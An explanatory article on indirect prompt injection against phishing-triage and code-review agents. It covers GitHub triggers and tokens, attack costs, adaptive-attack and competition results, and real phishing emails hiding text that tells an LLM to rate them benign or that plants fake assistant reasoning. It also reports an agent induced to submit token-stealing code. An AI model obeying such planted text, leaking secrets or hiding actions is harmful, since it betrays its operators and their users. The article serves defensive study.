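# Security and code-review agents that read attacker-controlled content

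## What phishing-analysis and code-review agents read and what they can do

A phishing-analysis agent uses a large language model to read an email reported as suspicious and decide whether it is an attack. A code-review agent reads a proposed change to a software project and comments on its quality and security. Related agents examine files that may be malware or sort alerts for a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's logs and responds to intrusions. All of these agents must read attacker-controlled content, meaning any text or file that an outsider can write and that the agent will read.

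The language model in a phishing-analysis or code-review agent only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, assembles the model's context (everything the model receives on a given run), loads its instructions and runs the tools it calls. What an attacker can achieve therefore depends on which text the harness puts into the context and which tools and credentials the agent can use.

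Deployment is easier to measure for code review than for email, because many projects publish the files that start their review agents. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of GitHub that found roughly 30,300 workflow files referring to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. These figures count files, not projects, and some of the files may sort bug reports or repair failing tests instead of reviewing changes. They also don't show how many of the files would run for a stranger's contribution. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the company PullFlow that one in seven proposed changes involved AI review in late 2025.

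Phishing agents run inside their customers' systems, so they can't be counted by searching public code. Microsoft introduced its Phishing Triage Agent in March 2025 and has since made it generally available. The agent is appealing because it could save analysts time. Microsoft estimates that 90 percent of the emails people report as phishing are harmless, and that an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to establish that about one of them (Petri, *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations*, 2025).

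### One reported email

When an employee reports a message in Microsoft's product, the report creates an alert. The agent assigns the alert to itself and starts work without waiting for an analyst. According to Microsoft, it can analyse screenshots and the email's body, "detonate" links and files (open them in a safe environment to see what they do), consult threat-intelligence feeds, and search the organisation's other security data. The agent in Stellar Cyber's *User Reported Phishing Email Alerts* works similarly. It parses the email, extracts observables (details it can look up, such as a sender's address or a link), checks them against internal and outside intelligence, and issues an alert with a verdict and a threat score.

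The sender of an email has more places to write than the recipient normally sees.

| Part of the email | Can an outsider write it? |
|---|---|
| Headers | Mostly. The sender chooses the display name, subject, reply-to address and any extra headers. The receiving mail server adds its own delivery record and the results of its sender checks. |
| Plain-text part | Yes |
| HTML part | Yes, including comments in the markup and text that styling hides from view |
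| Links | Yes: the visible label, the address and, where the attacker runs the site, the page behind it |
| Attachments | Yes: the file name, the contents and the properties stored inside the file |
| The organisation's own alerts and its analysts' feedback | Not directly |

Many emails contain both a plain-text and an HTML version of the message, and mail programs usually display the HTML. The sender can make the two versions different, so a harness that passes only the plain text to the model may show it a different message from the one the employee reported. The headers that the receiving server adds are harder to forge, but a passed authentication check shows only that a domain authorised the message, and an attacker can register a domain.

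Tool results can also contain text written by the attacker. When the agent opens a link and takes a screenshot, the attacker's text on that page enters the context as the output of a tool the operator installed.

The agent in Microsoft's product has fairly narrow permissions. Its identity needs permission to read basic security data, Security Copilot, email metadata and email content, and to manage alerts so that it can classify them. A customer can also attach the agent to an existing user account, but the agent then inherits all of that account's permissions, so Microsoft recommends a dedicated account with minimal permissions. Analysts can teach the agent in plain language, and it applies the stored lessons to similar emails later.

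The agent produces a verdict with a written explanation. If it judges the email harmless, it classifies the alert as a false positive and resolves it. If it judges the email malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. An analyst will therefore review a wrong "phishing" verdict, but a wrong "harmless" verdict gets reviewed only if someone goes back through the closed alerts. Such a mistake is unlikely to stand out when nine in ten reports are harmless.

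Other vendors leave the final decision to a person. In Red Canary's *Reviewing and Assessing Reported Phishes*, the agent recommends a classification, and a human analyst always makes the final determination. Microsoft has moved towards more automation. It has renamed its agent the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it, in preview, to some cloud and identity alerts, where the attacker's text may arrive in logs instead of an inbox.

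### One pull request

A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a code repository, submitted for review before the maintainers merge it. Anyone with a GitHub account can copy a public repository (the copy is called a fork), change the copy and open a pull request from it, so the author can be a stranger.

Alexopoulos and colleagues describe how this works at strapi, an open-source project with about 71,000 stars on GitHub. The repository contains a workflow, a file that lists automated steps and the events that start them. When somebody opens a pull request or marks one as ready for review, GitHub starts a continuous integration (CI) runner, a temporary machine that runs the workflow. The runner downloads a working copy of the repository, then launches the Claude Code Action with a prompt in which strapi's developers ask for a review of code quality and security, including input validation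 and authorisation logic. The agent posts its findings as comments on the pull request.

Review agents of this type can also search the project's files, inspect its history and search the web. Other review agents, such as CodeRabbit and Greptile, are GitHub Apps that a project installs and configures without seeing how they work internally. They also start when a pull request opens and read the author's description of the change.

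| Material | Can an outsider write it? |
|---|---|
| Title and description | Yes |
| Commit messages | Yes |
| Changed code, including the comments inside it | Yes |
| Discussion comments | Yes, where the project lets the public comment |
| Files already in the repository | No, unless the maintainers merge an outsider's change |
| Files that the pull request adds or alters | Yes, including configuration files that a harness may load as instructions from the project's owner |

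The PR metadata consists of the title, description and commit messages. A reviewer needs it because the code alone often does not show why someone changed it. The author is best placed to explain the change but may be the attacker.

As with email, the model can receive different text from what a person sees. GitHub descriptions can contain HTML comments, which browsers don't display but which remain in the raw text. Microsoft found an injection attempt hidden this way in an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository.

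Microsoft notes that, depending on the workflow, the runner may hold cloud credentials, tokens for publishing software packages, keys for outside services and a repository token, in addition to the code under review. The agent may have access to a shell, files and GitHub's API. In simpler configurations, it writes comments and recommends accepting or rejecting the change. In more advanced ones, it can edit files, create commits and open pull requests.

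### Forks, tokens and triggers

The event that starts a GitHub workflow largely determines what a stranger's pull request can access. GitHub gives each job a credential, the GITHUB_TOKEN, that lets it act on the repository. GitHub can also give the job the project's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

Under the `pull_request` trigger, GitHub runs the workflow file from the proposed merge, so the author of a fork can change the workflow. GitHub therefore gives these runs a read-only token, withholds the other secrets and applies approval rules to forks, according to its *Securely using pull_request_target*.

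The `pull_request_target` trigger takes the workflow file from the project's own default branch instead. Outsiders cannot change that file, so GitHub gives the run the project's secrets and a token with write access. This is safe as long as the workflow executes nothing from the fork, but workflow authors often check out the fork's code and then build or test it. This mistake, known as a "pwn request", has led to several supply-chain compromises.

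This scheme does not suit review agents well. An agent on a runner typically needs a key to the model provider's service, but a fork's run does not receive secrets such as this key under `pull_request`. Isbarov and colleagues therefore call `pull_request_target` the natural choice for projects that want fully automated review of outside contributions, and they had to switch Google's workflow to that trigger for their tests. GitHub's rule for the trigger also assumes that a workflow can inspect a fork's files as data without running them. That assumption is weaker when a language model reads the files, because their text can influence which commands the agent runs even if no code from the fork executes.

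In June 2026, GitHub released version 7 of its standard checkout step, which refuses to fetch a fork's pull-request code in `pull_request_target` workflows unless the workflow's author opts out (GitHub, 2026). The change does not cover workflows that fetch the code with other commands, or those that start when somebody comments on an issue. According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), the company plans to block the trigger in public repositories from 2 December 2026 unless a policy explicitly allows it. Private repositories will still allow it by default. A public project whose review agent depends on the trigger will have to allow it, which will expose the project to the same attacks as before.

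### Indirect prompt injection

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a code review, the sequence might begin with the vendor's general instructions and continue with the project's prompt, the pull request's description, the changed code and the results of each tool the agent has used. Markers separate these parts, and training teaches the model to give the operator's part more weight, but no separate mechanism enforces that weighting. A database can accept commands and user data through separate channels, so that the data never runs as a command. A language model offers no such guarantee, because it interprets text from the operator and text from a stranger by the same process.

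In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a model has to process, to steer the model away from what its operator wants. The attack is indirect because the operator's own software delivers the text, and the attacker never addresses the model in a conversation. Isbarov and colleagues draw the trust boundary between the operator's instructions (the system prompt, the workflow file and the vendor's prompts) and outside content such as titles, descriptions, issues and code under review. An injection crosses the boundary when the agent follows instructions from the outside content.

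Deleting everything that looks like an instruction would not solve the problem, because honest emails and pull requests are full of instructions. For example, a colleague might ask the reader to open a document, or a contributor might ask the reviewer to start with the authentication module. Hostile text also doesn't have to be a command. A false statement that another team has already checked a function may be enough to make a reviewer skip it.

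### What an attack can cost

Verdict manipulation makes the agent reach a wrong judgment without making it misuse a tool. For example, a phishing agent calls a malicious email safe, or a code reviewer misses a vulnerability it would otherwise have reported. Removing the agent's tools doesn't directly prevent this, because the agent's job is to issue a verdict. The damage depends on what happens after the verdict. A maintainer may still read the code after the agent reviews it, but a closed phishing alert may get no further review.

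In action hijacking, an attacker gets the agent to misuse its tools or credentials, for instance to post a secret token in a public comment or add malicious code to a file. A review agent with a shell, a token with write access and a way to publish text gives an attacker many more actions to hijack than a phishing agent that can only read mail and manage alerts.

Exhaustion attacks use up the defender's time or money. Phishing-analysis agents run on metered capacity, and Microsoft shows its customers the cost per email processed. False alarms also take up analysts' time, since every alert the agent marks as malicious waits for one of them.

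Isbarov and colleagues worked out the price of the same attack on code review with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. GitHub allows up to 65,536 characters in a pull request's description, which come to about 22,100 tokens for that model. The attacker's text fills the description and induces the model to answer at the full 32,000 tokens that the tested setting allowed. At $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million of output, a single exchange costs

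(22,100 × $5 + 32,000 × $25) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.91.

The measured cost was higher, at $1.11, because the Claude Code Action resends the conversation so far to the model at every step, so the project pays for the same input several times. If GitHub did not throttle them first, a hundred such pull requests would cost a project about $111 and use about 400 minutes of runner time. That would be a nuisance for a company and a more serious expense for a volunteer project, while the attacker needs only a free account. A run in which the model refused to comply still cost $0.32.

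## Why the input should be presumed hostile

Presuming that input is hostile means designing an agent as though an attacker had written every email or pull request it reads. The agent can still conclude that an email is harmless. The presumption affects how far the agent relies on the author's statements and what it can do while reading them.

### The argument in steps

1. Some of the input is malicious, which is why the agent exists. Nobody would pay for phishing analysis of a mailbox that attackers never wrote to. Code review mostly catches honest mistakes, but projects such as strapi also ask their agents to look for vulnerabilities, and a contributor can add one on purpose.
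2. The attacker chooses the content, and can therefore leave out whatever the agent is known to look for.
3. Submitting the content starts the agent. A stranger's pull request can start a review, and an employee's report starts the phishing agent, before any maintainer or analyst has looked at the text.
4. The attacker can try again, or practise on a copy first. Microsoft found someone attacking an AI workflow in a fork of a large documentation project, apparently to learn which texts worked before using them elsewhere.
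5. No known method reliably makes a language model treat one part of its input as instructions and another part only as data.

An operator therefore can't count on the model to detect every attack, so the rest of the system has to limit the damage from the ones it misses. The argument is much weaker for an agent that reads only the work of a project's own staff, unless someone steals a staff member's account.

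*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 8 December 2025, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects ordinary data. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that language models have no equivalent of the separate channels for commands and data that protect a database, because they only predict the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to give instructions priority, mark the untrusted text or try to detect attacks, but in his view all of these impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't contain one.

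He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and he describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and reconsidering the use of a language model at all where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

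This is a judgment about current models, not a proof. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier goes further and calls preventing prompt injection impossible in the general case. One of his readers objected that the paper he cited concerns jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. Even if prevention is possible in principle, nobody has a reliable method today, which is reason enough to presume the input hostile.

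### Why a good test score is not enough

Developers usually test a phishing detector on emails whose correct labels they know. The score predicts future accuracy only if future emails resemble the test emails, and attackers have a strong incentive to write ones that don't.

Suppose an agent catches 99 percent of 10,000 phishing emails in a test and misses the other 100. An attacker who writes without regard to the agent gets about one email in a hundred past it, but one who works out what the 100 missed emails have in common, and writes only emails of that kind, may get through almost every time. The agent would still score 99 percent if the developers repeated their test.

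In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, which usually used fixed collections of known attacks or weak automated ones. The researchers used adaptive attacks, in which a program typically proposes a text, scores the defended model's response and uses the score to write a better text. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

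Two of the defences show how misleading a fixed test can be. Spotlighting uses special markers to distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against them, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. People in an online contest also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

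Nasr and colleagues showed that a defense can stop nearly all fixed attacks and still fail almost completely against an attacker who adapts. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they measured forbidden answers and unwanted actions, not wrong verdicts on emails, so their results don't show how far a phishing agent's accuracy would fall.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

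1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that resists 95 percent of individual attacks (p = 0.05) would have about a 92 percent chance of failing at least once in 50 attempts (k = 50), since 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

The formula gives the wrong answer when attempts are not independent. If an attack always works on 5 percent of agents and never on the rest, the average success rate is still 5 percent, but an attacker who sends the same text to one agent 50 times gains nothing after the first attempt. If an attack works 10 percent of the time on half the agents and never on the other half, the average is again 5 percent, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds against a randomly chosen agent is about 50 percent, not 92 percent. An attacker who learns from each failure can also raise p, which makes the formula's answer too low.

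Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has published success rates for single and repeated attempts. The table's Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Schneier on Security. The last column gives the formula's result for the single-attempt rate.

| Model and date | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
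|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula overstates the attacker's chances in every row, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Repetition still helps the attacker a great deal. Attackers given ten attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded about seven times as often as those given one.

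Small models may fit the formula more closely. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that attempts against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, were close to independent. The estimated chance of success reached 99.6 percent after ten attempts, or 93.6 percent if the attacker sent the same prompt each time.

The number of useful attempts also depends on where the agent is deployed. Someone attacking a code-review agent on a public repository can often read its comments, revise the pull request and try again until a maintainer notices or blocks the account. A phisher usually can't see the agent's verdict, and an employee has to report each email before the agent reads it. But the phisher can email hundreds of employees at once.

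### What a precaution is worth

Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on how often attacks succeed and what they cost. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that one item in 10,000 carries a successful attack, and that each such attack costs the organisation $500,000. The expected loss per item is

$500,000 / 10,000 = $50.

Precautions that prevent the loss save money if they cost less than $50 per item. If they stop only half of the attacks, they must cost less than $25 per item.

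A full human check might meet the $50 limit, since an analyst can need 30 minutes for one reported email, which would cost $40 at $80 an hour. But checking every email this way would leave the agent with little to do, and if only one item in 100,000 carried a successful attack, the $40 check would prevent an expected loss of at most $5 per item. Removing a credential that the agent doesn't need is usually better value. If that took $20,000 of engineering work, it would cost $2 per item over 10,000 items, and less as the agent processed more.

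The rate of successful attacks is the least reliable number in such a calculation. An organisation can estimate it from past incidents, but it may rise quickly once an attacker finds a text that works, because the attacker can reuse that text.

### Security tools attacked through what they inspect

Security software had to handle hostile input long before language models. Antivirus programs use code called parsers to read files in many formats, and parsers can have flaws. In 2017, Google researchers found a flaw in the engine behind Microsoft's Windows Defender that let a specially made file run an attacker's code when the engine scanned it. Sending the file by email could be enough, even if the recipient never opened the message, because the engine scanned files automatically.

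Attackers can also plant false entries in logs, because applications record text that outsiders supply, such as the username in a failed login. In log injection, an attacker puts a line break in that text so that whatever follows looks like a separate entry. An analyst may then believe in an event that never happened. This resembles verdict manipulation, since the attacker misleads the analyst by corrupting the evidence.

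Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, was closer to action hijacking. Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, interpreted certain expressions in the text it recorded. An attacker could put such an expression into a username or web request that developers only meant to log, and the library would fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

Engineers fixed each of these weaknesses in ordinary code by correcting the parser, encoding line breaks before writing them to the log, and removing the feature that interpreted logged text. David C likewise contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, which security researchers first described in the 1990s. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them, and became rare once better defaults spread. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build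 language models into most of their applications, this time without an equally complete fix.

### Most emails and pull requests are honest

There is good reason not to treat every author as a criminal. Microsoft estimates that nine in ten phishing reports are harmless, so an agent that called every report malicious would be useless. A code reviewer that rejected every stranger's contribution would defeat the purpose of an open-source project.

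Presuming that input is hostile doesn't require suspecting the person who wrote it. A bank checks the signature on every large cheque without accusing each customer of forgery. Likewise, an operator can deny a review agent access to publishing keys whatever the contributor's intentions, and an honest contributor will probably never notice.

Attackers can also imitate the honest majority. In the documentation project that Microsoft described, the attacker presented the malicious change as an ordinary request for "diagnostic telemetry", data that helps developers find faults. The agent made the change and proposed it for merging. If a maintainer had accepted it, the site would have run code that stole visitors' session tokens, which keep them logged in.

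Most authors are honest, which lowers the expected loss per item enough to rule out burdensome precautions for every email. This is a reason to prefer limits that are easy to apply to the whole system and to save human attention for the decisions that matter most.

### Context improves judgment

A code-review agent that sees only the changed lines may not know whether a new permission is a mistake or the purpose of the change. A phishing-detection agent works better if it knows that the company buys from the supplier named on an invoice. Withholding all context would make these agents worse at their ordinary work.

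But the value of context depends on who wrote it. A purchasing record from the company's own system is evidence that the supplier is genuine, while a sentence in the email about a long business relationship is only a claim that a phisher would probably include. The agent can read both, as long as it checks the claim against a source the sender can't write to.

One of the successful attack texts that Nasr and colleagues published told the agent it had to complete the malicious steps before continuing with the user's request. Prompt Sandwiching failed against it because repeating the user's request doesn't help when the model treats the malicious steps as part of that request.

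### Newer models resist injection

Resistance to indirect prompt injection has improved a great deal. In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a public competition to test it, sponsored by AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

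Each of the 41 scenarios gave the model an ordinary task, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages or working on code. The participant could write in one place that an attacker might control, such as the body of a marketing email or the description of a pull request. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model took a specified harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final answer. An automatic check tested for the action, and a language model judged the answer.

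Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3 percent of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was 2.5 percent across the coding scenarios. These averages include every failed experiment, so they understate what a persistent attacker can achieve. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

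Dziemian and colleagues also took a selection of attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises on a resistant model may therefore find attacks that work on many others.

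The competition was easier than a real attack in one respect, since participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also ran the models without vendors' external filters, and most without extended reasoning, which may have made the models easier to beat. Most importantly for phishing analysis, the competition mainly measured harmful actions, and a model that refuses an attacker's instructions may still believe the attacker's false claims.

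Gray Swan has repeated the competition through 2026, with rounds as recent as August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models have done much better on its tests. In July 2026, attackers given up to 15 attempts beat Claude Opus 5 in only 2.0 percent of cases. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the model, with Anthropic's own software around it, also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. These results are strong evidence that operators can considerably reduce risk by choosing a resistant model.

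Newer or more capable models aren't always more resistant. In a test without safeguards, Anthropic measured attack success rates of 3.70 percent for Opus 5, 29.7 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, all with extended reasoning. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, reports 26.3 percent for GPT-5, 12.6 percent for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4 percent for the small GPT-5-Nano. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between general ability and resistance, and attribute the differences in resistance mostly to model family and training.

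A single published figure may mislead an operator, because results can vary with the test and the ranking of models can even reverse. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers beat OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, in 20.0, 30.4 and 43.9 percent of cases respectively within 15 attempts. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, Luna did best at 2.94 percent and Sol worst at 3.77 percent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Results for Claude Opus 4.8 also varied. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5 percent of single attempts against it succeeded, but VentureBeat reports 7.03 percent when Gray Swan's automated attacker targeted it in a coding environment, or 2.09 percent with safeguards.

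Better models also make better attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this in 100 synthetic scenarios. In each, the attacker tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The calls were harmless, so a model couldn't pass just by recognising danger. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that saw the results of their attempts, shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

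When Google's Flash models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in every scenario through 150 attempts. When Argon was also the attacker, the defending Argon resisted in 87 percent of scenarios through 150 attempts and in 66 percent through all 320. The earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in only 10 percent through all 320 attempts, and the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 1 percent each. Argon was better than weaker attackers at making the unwanted call look like a step the user's task required.

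These experiments left out the defences that Google normally places around its models. In a separate test with those defences in place, a version of the attack driven by GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. That attacker was weaker and had only 25 attempts per scenario, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the defences.

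## Emails and web pages written to mislead a phishing-analysis agent

Since August 2025, security companies and independent analysts have found phishing emails containing text that seems to address a language model. Researchers have also measured how such text affects models' verdicts, mostly on phishing websites.

### How people and models come to read different text

Most emails contain HTML, the markup language of web pages, which lets the sender hide text by setting its size to zero, making it transparent, matching its colour to the background or putting it in a box with no height. The recipient can't see the words, but they remain in the message's source. Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, calls this "hidden text salting". Its *Too salty to handle*, whose data run to September 2025, describes a scam email that impersonated PayPal and hid a cheerful order confirmation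 in type one pixel high.

Senders often combine several methods of hiding text, so that it stays hidden if a security tool undoes one. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes phishing emails in which the hidden passage had zero height, a clipping rule cut away anything still visible, and an indent pushed the first line about 10,000 pixels off the screen.

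Attackers also break up words and phrases with invisible text. They may put zero-width characters between the letters of a brand name, or insert random words at font size zero into a phrase such as "your password expired". The recipient sees the normal text, but a filter that searches the source for the exact name or phrase doesn't find it.

Attackers most often hide content in the body of the email, according to Cisco Talos. They also use HTML attachments and the preheader, the preview text that an inbox shows after the subject line.

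The sender can also put the lure in the HTML and something entirely different in the plain-text part, which few recipients will ever open.

Which of these texts reaches the model depends on the harness.

| What the harness gives the model | Text at size zero or set not to display | Text almost the colour of the background | Text found only in the plain-text part |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML source | Included | Included | Missing |
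| Plain-text part | Missing | Missing | Included |
| Screenshot of the displayed email | Missing | Included, but faint | Missing |

A harness that passes on several of these gives the model more evidence, but it also gives the attacker more places to insert misleading text. A screenshot comes closest to what the employee saw, but a model may read faint text that a person overlooks.

### Four ways to influence the verdict

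The simplest technique is to include an instruction to classify the message as safe. This works only if the model follows the instruction, so training models to resist prompt injection is a direct defense against it.

False claims about context or authority can lead the model to reason its way to the wrong conclusion. A phishing page might be labeled as a university research project, or an email might include a statement that a security system has already verified the sender. If the model believes a claim it can't check, it can give the wrong verdict even while following its operator's instructions and weighing all the evidence.

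In dilution, the attacker surrounds the lure with harmless text, such as a newsletter, a short story or meeting notes, so that the message as a whole resembles ordinary mail. The added text gives no instructions and makes no claims about the email.

This technique is much older than language models. Many spam filters of the 2000s scored an email by the words in it, using figures for how often each word appeared in spam and in ordinary mail. In a "good word" attack, the spammer added words typical of ordinary mail to lower the score. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that "rewards" is eight times as common in spam as in ordinary mail, and "expires" and "card" are each four times as common. A filter that starts from even odds and treats the words as independent gives an email containing all three odds of

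8 × 4 × 4 = 128 to 1

of being spam, which is a probability of about 99 percent. The spammer now hides ten words such as "puppy" and "notes" in the email, each twice as common in ordinary mail as in spam. Each one halves the odds, which fall to

128 × (1/2)^10 = 0.125 to 1,

or a probability of about 11 percent. The recipient sees the same lure as before.

*Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) describes current campaigns as using an old spam technique against AI filters. But an attack that defeated a filter that multiplies odds word by word won't necessarily defeat a language model. The model processes words in context and may detect that a story about a puppy has nothing to do with an expiring gift card.

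There is little direct evidence on how well dilution works against language models. In one example, Cisco Talos had GPT-4o mini, a small model released in 2024, analyze the source of a phishing email that impersonated Outlook. Adding a small amount of hidden text changed the model's reading of the email's sentiment from "neutral" to "positive". Other hidden text changed its reading of the intent from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". A filter might use such readings to reach a verdict, but Talos tested only one email and didn't ask the model whether it was phishing.

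The last technique is to add text meant to prolong the model's reasoning, such as a request to consider the message from many perspectives before answering. The model might run out of time or reach its output limit before it gives a verdict, or lose track of the evidence in a long answer. If the harness delivers emails when the analysis fails, the attacker can get a phishing email delivered without convincing the model that it is safe.

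### What attackers have sent

In August 2025, an analyst whom Cyber Security News identifies as Anurag described a phishing email that warned Gmail users of an expiring password and led them through a fake CAPTCHA to a fake Gmail login page. The email's plain-text part contained a passage written like a prompt, which asked for many layers of inference and at least ten separate perspectives. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, suggests that the passage could delay a security team's AI tools or lead them to a wrong verdict, but doesn't name any product in which this happened. The analyst wasn't certain of the attacker's intent and acknowledged that the passage might be meaningless filler or a false flag.

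The intent is clearer in a false Booking.com invoice sent on 6 September 2025. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports that the security company StrongestLayer found a large block of hidden text in the email. Part of the text addressed an "LLM" and told it to classify the email as benign. It also supplied a ready-made assessment that the email was a standard invoice from a business partner and posed little risk. Irrelevant comments in several languages surrounded this text, probably to confuse tools that detect an email's language.

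The invoice's HTML attachment exploited Follina, a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched in 2022, to download and run a second file. That file contained more text addressed to a language model, so the attacker seems to have expected AI tools to inspect the malware as well as the email. SC Media gives no example of a deployed filter that the email fooled. StrongestLayer's chief technology officer, Muhammad Rizwan, told the outlet that security tools often clean their input more thoroughly than general chatbots do, but are still vulnerable to the same types of attack because they use similar technology.

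The email-security company Sublime Security has published three cases from 2026. Bertiger and Wescott, who work there, describe two that used only dilution. A scam about renewing cloud storage included the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in size-zero type, presumably because spam filters had let the newsletter through before. A fake health-insurance announcement included a long fictional passage about colleagues discussing a guide, with the text almost the same colour as the background. Sublime's AI analyst flagged the insurance email as malicious and identified its irrelevant story as an attempt to evade filters. Sublime also caught the storage scam, using signals such as brand impersonation, suspicious links and a first-time sender.

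*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a third case, an email that invited the recipient to review a shared document. Below this lure, the email contained a long blank space, then a paragraph in small grey type, then an unrelated conversation copied from a customer-support system. The paragraph was written to look like data about the user's open browser tabs. It continued in the first person, as though an AI assistant were explaining how it used that data, and broke off partway through a statement that the assistant ignored any embedded instructions.

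Scholten and Filar think the attacker wanted a security model to adopt this text as its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link. They mention other possible purposes, such as identifying the phishing kit. A browser assistant that the attacker used to write the email may even have left the paragraph there by accident. Sublime's AI analyst flagged these emails as malicious, and Scholten and Filar give no evidence that the emails fooled any other system.

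Dilution is far more common than prompt injections that give a model explicit commands. Bertiger and Wescott put those at less than 1 percent of what Sublime sees. Barracuda detected more than a million diluted phishing emails between April and July 2026, all promising rewards, points or gift cards. The attackers sent them from compromised websites or from lookalike domains set up to pass a standard authentication check. Barracuda says that hidden text can change a language model's assessment of an email, but reports no test of how often it does.

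Hidden French words in a phishing email caused Microsoft's mail-filtering service to misidentify the email's language, according to Cisco Talos. The email impersonated the retailer Harbor Freight, and its visible text was in English. Detecting a language is much simpler than judging whether an email is phishing, though, and Talos doesn't say that the mistake changed the final verdict.

None of these cases shows a deployed language model classifying a phishing email as safe because of planted text. This is only weak evidence that the models resist such attacks, because security companies mostly publish the attacks they caught. An email that fooled a filter would probably reach an employee's inbox without anyone learning why.

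### An experiment on phishing websites

In *Clouding the Mirror* (February 2026, revised October), Koide, Nakano and Chiba tested language models on phishing websites, which an agent may open when it follows a link in an email. They built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and wrote 25 injection messages. They put each message in eight places, such as the page title, a comment in the code or text camouflaged against the background. They made a separate page for each combination of brand, message and place, 2,000 in total.

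Each model received a page's HTML source, a screenshot and the web address, and had to return a structured answer with a true-or-false verdict and a reason. The addresses were random strings of letters, which should have made the pages easy to recognise as fake. Without an injection, every model identified all ten pages as phishing in each of five trials.

The researchers compared a short prompt that only asked whether the site was phishing, a detailed prompt that explained how to inspect the domain, appearance and code, and InjectDefuser, their own defence. They tried three kinds of injection on 25 real phishing sites, which produced 225 pages. The models had correctly identified all 25 as phishing before the researchers altered them. The table gives attack success rates.

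| Model | Imitation pages: short prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser | Real pages: short prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
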